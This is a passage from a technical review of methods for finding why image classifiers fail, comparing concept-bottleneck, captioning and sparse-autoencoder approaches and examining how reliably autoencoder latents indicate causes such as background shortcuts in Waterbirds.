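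ConceptScope's score of 100% on Waterbirds therefore doesn't show that it beats CB-SLICE, which scored 78% to 83% on a much harder set of images. Nobody has run both on the same images, and only CB-SLICE uses the classifier's errors.

### Concepts from language models

Labelling 116 concepts by hand takes a lot of work, so several methods get the concepts from language models. HiBug2, for example, normally uses a model that accepts images to write the tags. Zhang and colleagues tested it on an object detection benchmark for which three researchers had defined 21 kinds of error. HiBug2 reached a Precision@10 of 0.63, compared with 0.73 for their own method, GH-ESD, which tests whole sentences such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

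Precision@10 doesn't measure how much reading each method requires. HiBug2 returned 3,666 combinations of tags, of which 36% were related to a true error slice, so a user would have to discard more than 2,300. GH-ESD returned 102 hypotheses, of which 74% were related to a true slice. Zhang and colleagues argue that separate tags can't express relations, since "bicycle", "person" and "occluded" don't show which object hides the other. Their comparison may favour GH-ESD somewhat, because the language model that judged whether a result matched a true slice had also written GH-ESD's hypotheses.

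Bias-to-Text, the captioning method from Kim and colleagues, works without a list. It takes keywords from the captions of misclassified images and uses CLIP to compare each keyword with the images of the class. A keyword scores high if it fits the misclassified images better than the correctly classified ones. If "forest" has an average similarity of 0.25 to the waterbirds that a classifier misses and 0.20 to those it recognises, the forest may be contributing to the errors. In ImageNet, the method found a link between bees and flowers.

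The keywords depend on the captioning model's output and on CLIP's associations. For a slice of women whom a classifier had labelled as men, Bias-to-Text returned "native" and Domino returned "man", and neither word comes from anything the classifier computed. Konforti and colleagues warn that explanations like these can carry the biases of the models that produce them.

Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, drop the real images as well. Their method, published in March 2026, needs only the probabilities that a classifier returns, so it could work on a commercial system whose weights and training data are secret. It looks for a text description of whatever makes the classifier most confident in a class:

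1. An image generator turns a short prompt into a picture.
2. The classifier returns the probability of the chosen class.
3. UNBOX compares this probability with a moving average of earlier ones and with a target value.
4. One language model uses the comparison to suggest a change, and another rewrites the prompt in at most 20 words.

Suppose the probability is 0.60, the moving average is 0.45 and the target is 0.90. The prompt is improving but is still 0.30 short of the target, so the language model might be told to continue in the same direction with moderate changes. If the probability stops rising, the language model tries a different scene. UNBOX stores the prompts that score well and finally lists the words associated with the highest probabilities.

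Carnemolla and colleagues report that these words reveal the misleading cues in Waterbirds and CelebA, and that UNBOX performs competitively with methods that have access to the classifier's weights. Like ConceptScope, UNBOX can find a cue even if the test set has no bias-conflicting images. But the words describe everything that raises the probability, including the bird itself, so someone still has to decide which ones are shortcuts. Also, if the generator usually puts a gull beside the sea, "gull" may score well because of the sea. Measuring how often the classifier fails without the cue would still require real, labelled images.

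### What a concept list leaves out

The label predictor receives only the concepts, so changing one shows exactly how it affects the prediction. Ablating an SAE latent isolates its effect less well, because the same information may reach the classifier by other routes.

CB-SLICE can only name concepts on its list. Konforti and colleagues state that the labels must be complete and accurate enough to describe the failures. If someone left the four backgrounds off the Waterbirds list, the encoder could still use the lake when predicting a bird's size, but CB-SLICE would explain the errors by size alone. The explanation would give no sign that the background was involved.

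A dictionary is less likely to have this gap because nobody chooses its entries in advance. ConceptScope's dictionary has separate latents for landing aircraft and flying aircraft, and others for dog leashes and car accidents. Few people would think to list all of these. However, a dictionary can still miss faint or rare cues.

CB-SLICE also diagnoses a bottleneck model, which may not fail in the same way as the classifier in use. On images of waterbirds on land, the ordinary ResNet-18 was 75% accurate and the sequentially trained bottleneck model was 48% accurate, so some of the errors that CB-SLICE explains are ones the ordinary network doesn't make. Konforti and colleagues point out that developers can build a bottleneck on top of an existing network, which would make the two models more similar but not identical.

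The bottleneck model from *Discover-then-Name* uses SAE latents as its concepts. Clustering its errors by latent, as CB-SLICE does by labelled concept, could reveal combinations such as size and background without a predefined list of concepts. This would mean dropping CB-SLICE's check of each predicted concept against a true label, because latents have no true labels. The keywords would also be only as clear as the names of the latents.

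## How reliable a latent is as evidence of a cause

Most diagnoses with a dictionary infer a cause from a latent's activity and its reference images. For example, if a latent is more active on images that a classifier gets wrong, and its reference images all show water, the conclusion is that water causes the errors. This conclusion can be wrong even if both observations are right. Something other than water may activate the latent, a retrained dictionary may give a "water" latent with a different effect, and a random direction might have done as well. Ablation can mislead too, because deleting a cue from one part of the network may not stop the classifier from using it.

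### Where a latent is active and what activates it

People usually name a patch latent after what its most active patches show. But attention moves information between patches at every layer, so in later layers the vector for one patch also describes other parts of the picture. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) describes a CLIP latent called "Despair". In one picture it is most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills elsewhere in the picture activate it, and only if there is also a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the active patch might have named the latent "floor".

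Their method, Causal Feature Explanation, starts from the latent's activation at one patch and scores the input patches using a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique that revealed the source tag on the horse photographs. The input patches with high scores form the latent's *effective receptive field*.

To test these scores, Han and colleagues started with a blank image and added patches of the original in order of score. The latent's activation recovered better with this order than with patches ordered by the latent's own activation. The improvement was modest for latents that are active in the same place as their cause. A mostly blank image is unlike anything in CLIP's training data, but that affects both orderings.

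Han and colleagues also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Latents that are active away from their cause were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22 of 24, where they made up about 14% of the sample. With only 100 latents, the true share in that layer could be from about 9% to 22%. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

ConceptScope takes its activations from a similar depth in a CLIP model of the same size. If one of its latents behaved like "Despair", the mask would hide the floor and leave the pills visible. The image's CLIP similarity to the class name would barely change, so ConceptScope would probably treat the concept as context even if the pills defined the class.

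A latent can also be active in the right place and still get the wrong name, because one patch shows several properties at once. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by changing a latent and turning the result back into a picture. If latent k has activation z_k and direction w_k, they replace the patch vector h with

$$h' = h + (\gamma-1)\,z_k\,w_k$$

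Setting γ to 0 ablates the latent, and setting it to 2 doubles it. Everything else in h stays the same, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A separately trained decoder then generates an image from the edited vectors. One latent was most active on birds with pale tails, but it could have been responding to the tail's colour, the tail's pose or the bird being in flight. Increasing the latent turned the tail white, which suggests that it responds to colour.

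Gu and colleagues measured how much such pictures help. They gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, evidence about a latent and asked it which of two new images with similar embeddings activates the latent more. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the language model's accuracy for latents of the image encoder DINOv3.

| Evidence about the latent | Birds (NABirds) | Cars | ImageNet |
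|---|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Images with high activation | 66.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Images with high and low activation | 73.0% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus edited pictures | 74.8% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Across four datasets and two encoders, the edited images raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 points in seven of eight settings and lowered it slightly in the eighth. Adding images with low activation helped more, by 1.7 to 6.9 points, and requires no decoder. This matters for the earlier cases because ConceptScope's latent names and the language model's assessments of chest X-ray latents were based on only the five most active images.

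The edits were also imprecise. When Gu and colleagues changed a patch latent, its measured response went in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for latents of the whole-image vector, which they changed through combinations of patch latents. An edited picture can therefore suggest what a latent responds to, but it is weak evidence by itself.

### Retraining the dictionary

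SAE training starts from random numbers, so training twice on the same data can give two different dictionaries. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) measured how much this changes a latent's causal effect. The model, AION-1, estimates properties of galaxies from images and other survey data, including a map that marks where the survey's software detected an object. Shifting this map by 25 pixels without changing the image lowered the median brightness estimate from 6.71 to 1.55 units. The model therefore relies heavily on the map, much as a bird classifier might rely on a lake.

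Kendiukhov trained 15 SAEs on one layer's activations, using both correct and shifted maps. From each SAE, he selected the latents that were much more active with a correct map and combined their directions into one vector. He then added this vector to the model's activations while the map was shifted and measured the *recovery*, the share of the lost brightness that this restored. If the estimate rose from 1.55 to 4.1, for instance, the recovery would be about 50%.

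The controls were a random vector, the leading directions from principal component analysis (PCA), and the difference between the average activations with correct maps and with shifted maps. All vectors had the same length, and Kendiukhov fixed the strength of the edit in advance.

| Source of the vector | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Random | 13.4% |
| 15 SAEs | 26.0–74.7%, median 52.2% |
| Difference in averages | 64.3% |
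| PCA | 68.1–73.4% |

Every dictionary beat the random vector, so the selected latents carried information about the map. But 13 of the 15 did worse than the difference in averages, which takes a single subtraction to compute. The next table covers the nine dictionaries with 32 active latents per input, for which Kendiukhov repeated the training with three random seeds.

| Latents in the dictionary | Variance left unexplained | Recovery, seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
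|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 4.9% | 62.8% | 63.9% | 45.5% |
| 8,192 | 3.1–3.2% | 31.5% | 26.0% | 34.2% |
| 32,768 | 4.8–5.1% | 54.2% | 69.7% | 52.2% |

Changing only the seed shifted recovery by up to 18.4 points. Better reconstruction did not mean higher recovery. The dictionaries with 8,192 latents reconstructed the activations best but had the lowest recovery with every seed. Of all 15 dictionaries, the one with the highest recovery had the worst reconstruction, and only 10.5% of its latents were ever active.

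The test covers one layer of one unusual model, and the result may be partly due to how Kendiukhov selected latents. He chose them by difference in activation, as Joseph and colleagues did for CLIP, rather than by measured effect. Ranking latents by attribution might have given steadier results. At higher edit strengths, even the random vector recovered up to 48%, so a large recovery means little without a control of equal size.

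ConceptScope's benchmark scores, by contrast, hardly differed across four seeds. But a latent can reliably find images of lakes without having the same effect on a prediction every time.

A latent can also be unstable within a single dictionary. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) paraphrased sentences and checked whether the latents active in GPT-2 stayed active. In their top-k SAEs, raising k from 32 to 128 improved the reconstruction but lowered the share of rare latents that stayed active after a paraphrase from 64.5% to 49.7%. Latents just above the cut-off disappeared 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those far above it. If image dictionaries behave the same way, a rare cue's latent could be inactive in a picture that clearly shows the cue. Slightly cropping or brightening the picture would be a simple test.

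### Random and simpler dictionaries

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents will contain some that match "water" fairly well by chance. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) therefore compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose training is restricted. In one version, the latents' directions stay fixed at random values. In another, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. A third fixes the encoder's weights, which largely determine when each latent is active.

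On the activations of language models, the best restricted version scored almost as well as the ordinary SAE on three common tests:

- how well a short description predicts when a latent is active (0.87 against 0.90)
- how well a single latent predicts a concept such as sentiment (0.69 against 0.72)
- how cleanly editing latents changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others (0.73 against 0.72)

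These are the best scores from different restricted versions, and the editing score comes from the version whose directions can move. With completely fixed directions, that score was about 0.56. Requiring a similarity of 0.8 with a random direction still leaves room for a good deal of learning, because the same latent can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with a real feature (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a similarity of up to 0.31 with a real feature, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

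The results therefore show that these tests barely separate a good dictionary from a badly handicapped one, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude. They don't show that SAE latents are no better than random ones. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of how people evaluate SAEs rather than a judgment of the method itself.

A second experiment used artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth type, plain top-k, recovered 43%. A dictionary could easily miss the direction for a shortcut that appears in few training images.

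For images, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs only by eye, on four layers of CLIP. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 had clearer themes than random ones, while many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) report stronger evidence for image dictionaries. They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on DINOv3's activations for ImageNet, then checked how well single latents matched labelled categories in ADE20K, such as "person" and "toilet". They compared the SAE with k-means clustering, PCA and semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SemiNMF), which rewrites activations as sums of learned parts in non-negative amounts.

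| Method | Mean average precision | Categories matched | Purity of the top 16 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.031 | 2.6% | 0.795 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 7.9% | 0.612 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 7.9% | 0.696 |
| SAE | 0.224 | 26.4% | 0.748 |

A category counts as matched if some latent detects it with an average precision of at least 0.3. The SAE matched more than three times as many categories as any other method. The standard SAE used an average of 379 latents per patch, more than the other methods did. But a variant limited to 64 predicted the categories slightly better, so the number of active latents doesn't explain the lead.

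The last column shows that a latent's top reference images can look consistent yet reveal little about the other images in which it is active. The k-means clusters look purer than the SAE's latents when judged only by their 16 most active patches, but the cluster that best matched "person" was active on roads.

The two studies are compatible. Beattie and colleagues show that an SAE describes images better than the older methods k-means, PCA and SemiNMF, but none of these is a random dictionary of the same size. Running the restricted SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues on ADE20K would show how much of the SAE's advantage comes from learning and how much from having 16,384 chances to match a category.

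A further comparison concerns error slices directly, but in text. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, trained small classifiers to recognise which online comments belong to a slice, with a limited number of membership labels. The inputs were either activations from the language model Llama 3.1 or SAE latents. For a slice called "disagree", the best results were:

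| Input | Linear SVM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 81.0% (3,500 labels) | 85.8% (250 labels) |
| SAE latents | 83.0% (1,000 labels) | 82.2% (1,460 labels) |

The linear classifier reached a higher accuracy with fewer labels when it was trained on the latents. A neural network trained on the original activations did best, but it needed careful tuning. These results suggest that an SAE makes a slice easier to separate with a simple rule, without adding information that the activations lacked. However, the activations and the latents came from different layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dictionary.

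### Cues that outlast their removal

A classifier can use water as a cue even if ablating a "water" latent changes nothing, as an experiment by Wang and Lu (2026) in *Inference Dynamics* shows. They used Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a similar dataset in which both the background and an added object are cues to the type of car. Each image x has a partner x′ with the cue removed. For Waterbirds, the partner shows the same bird on the opposite kind of background.

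Wang and Lu ran the classifier on both images. At one layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location in the original run with those from the partner's run, then let the rest of the network continue. If z is the original score for the predicted class, z′ the partner's score for that class and z_l the score after replacement at layer l, the *withdrawability* is

$$W_l=\frac{z-z_l}{z-z'}$$

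Suppose the "waterbird" score is 5.0 with a lake and 2.0 with a forest. If replacing the lake's activations at an early layer lowers the score to 2.3, W is 0.9, and the replacement has removed nearly all of the lake's influence. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 4.7, W is 0.1. By that layer, most of the lake's influence is somewhere else, for example in the patches that show the bird.

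Wang and Lu call a cue *locked in* once W stays at or below 0.2 for three layers in a row. They included only images in which removing the cue from the picture clearly lowered the score.

| Dataset | Network | Cues that lock in | Median depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% |
| Waterbirds | Vision transformer | 93.1% | 57% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% |
| UrbanCars | Vision transformer | 89.4% | 62% |

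Some lock-in is unavoidable in vision transformers that take their answer from the whole-image vector alone, as many do. Wang and Lu never replaced that vector, so changing the patches after the last layer of such a network can't affect the answer. But lock-in began earlier than this explains, at little more than half of the network's depth. Replacing a larger area around the cue delayed lock-in but did not prevent it.

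The depth also mattered for correcting errors. Wang and Lu trained a small module to fill in cue-free activations. Its best result before lock-in had a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than its best result after lock-in.

Wang and Lu replaced whole patch vectors and did not use a dictionary, so applying their result to latents is an inference. Their result suggests that ablating "water" only in the lake's patches, late in the network, could miss a strong dependence on water. Ablating the latent in every patch and in the whole-image vector is safer, but late in the network part of its influence may already have moved into other latents, such as "gull". This fits the CLIP experiments on Waterbirds, where Joseph and colleagues got their clearest gains from layers 3 to 7 of a 12-layer encoder, and could also help explain why most errors remained.

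Setting activations to zero can put the network in a state that no real image would produce, and this alone may change its prediction. Wang and Lu avoid this by taking the replacement values from a matching image without the cue.

### Checking one "water" latent

A hypothetical bird classifier built on CLIP's activations mislabels 100 held-out landbirds on water as waterbirds. A latent named "water" is twice as active on these images as on the landbirds the classifier labels correctly. All numbers in this example are invented.

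1. *Find out what activates the latent.* The latent's activation is 3.0 for a bird on a lake, 2.9 for the empty lake and 0.1 for the same bird in a forest, so the name is reasonable. If the empty lake had given 1.0, the latent would depend partly on the bird. Images with low activation deserve a look too, in case some of them show water.

2. *Retrain the dictionary.* With five seeds, ablating the best "water" latent corrects 31, 34, 28, 9 and 30 of the 100 errors. The fourth dictionary turns out to split water into "lake" and "ocean", and ablating both corrects 29. The honest result is the whole range, not the 34.

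3. *Compare with controls of the same strength.* Ablating other latents that are equally active corrects 4 errors on average. Subtracting the average difference between birds on water and the same birds on land corrects 33. The latent does carry information about water, but once someone suspects water, a simple subtraction works just as well. The dictionary's contribution was to suggest water in the first place. Accuracy on waterbirds needs checking too, in case the edit merely favours "landbird".

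4. *Try several layers.* With a separate SAE for each layer, ablation corrects 31 errors at layer 5 but only 3 at layer 10. Someone who tested only layer 10 would have dismissed the cue. Replacing the latent's value with its value for the same bird on land, instead of zero, gives 29 at layer 5, so the effect doesn't come from an unnatural activation.

5. *Change the picture.* Swapping the lake for a forest corrects 70 of the 100 errors, while swapping it for another lake corrects 5. The background therefore causes most of these errors, and the latent accounts for less than half of its effect. In the melanoma case, too, editing the images revealed a larger effect than the latents' attributions had suggested. Lakes and forests also differ in colour and brightness, so further swaps, such as a dark lake or a bright meadow, would be necessary to attribute the errors to water itself.

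6. *Test the measure on a shortcut of known strength.* *Hide and Seek* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which plants a shortcut in CelebA and COCO-Stuff images at 11 rates from 0% to 100%. As classifiers came to prefer the shortcut, the paper's method attributed less to the real concepts, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 between the attributions and the resulting accuracy gap. For the bird classifier, someone could train versions in which the background matches the bird in 50%, 75% and 95% of the images. If ablating "water" has the same effect in all three, even though swapping the background matters much more in the third, the ablation is not measuring how much the classifier relies on water.
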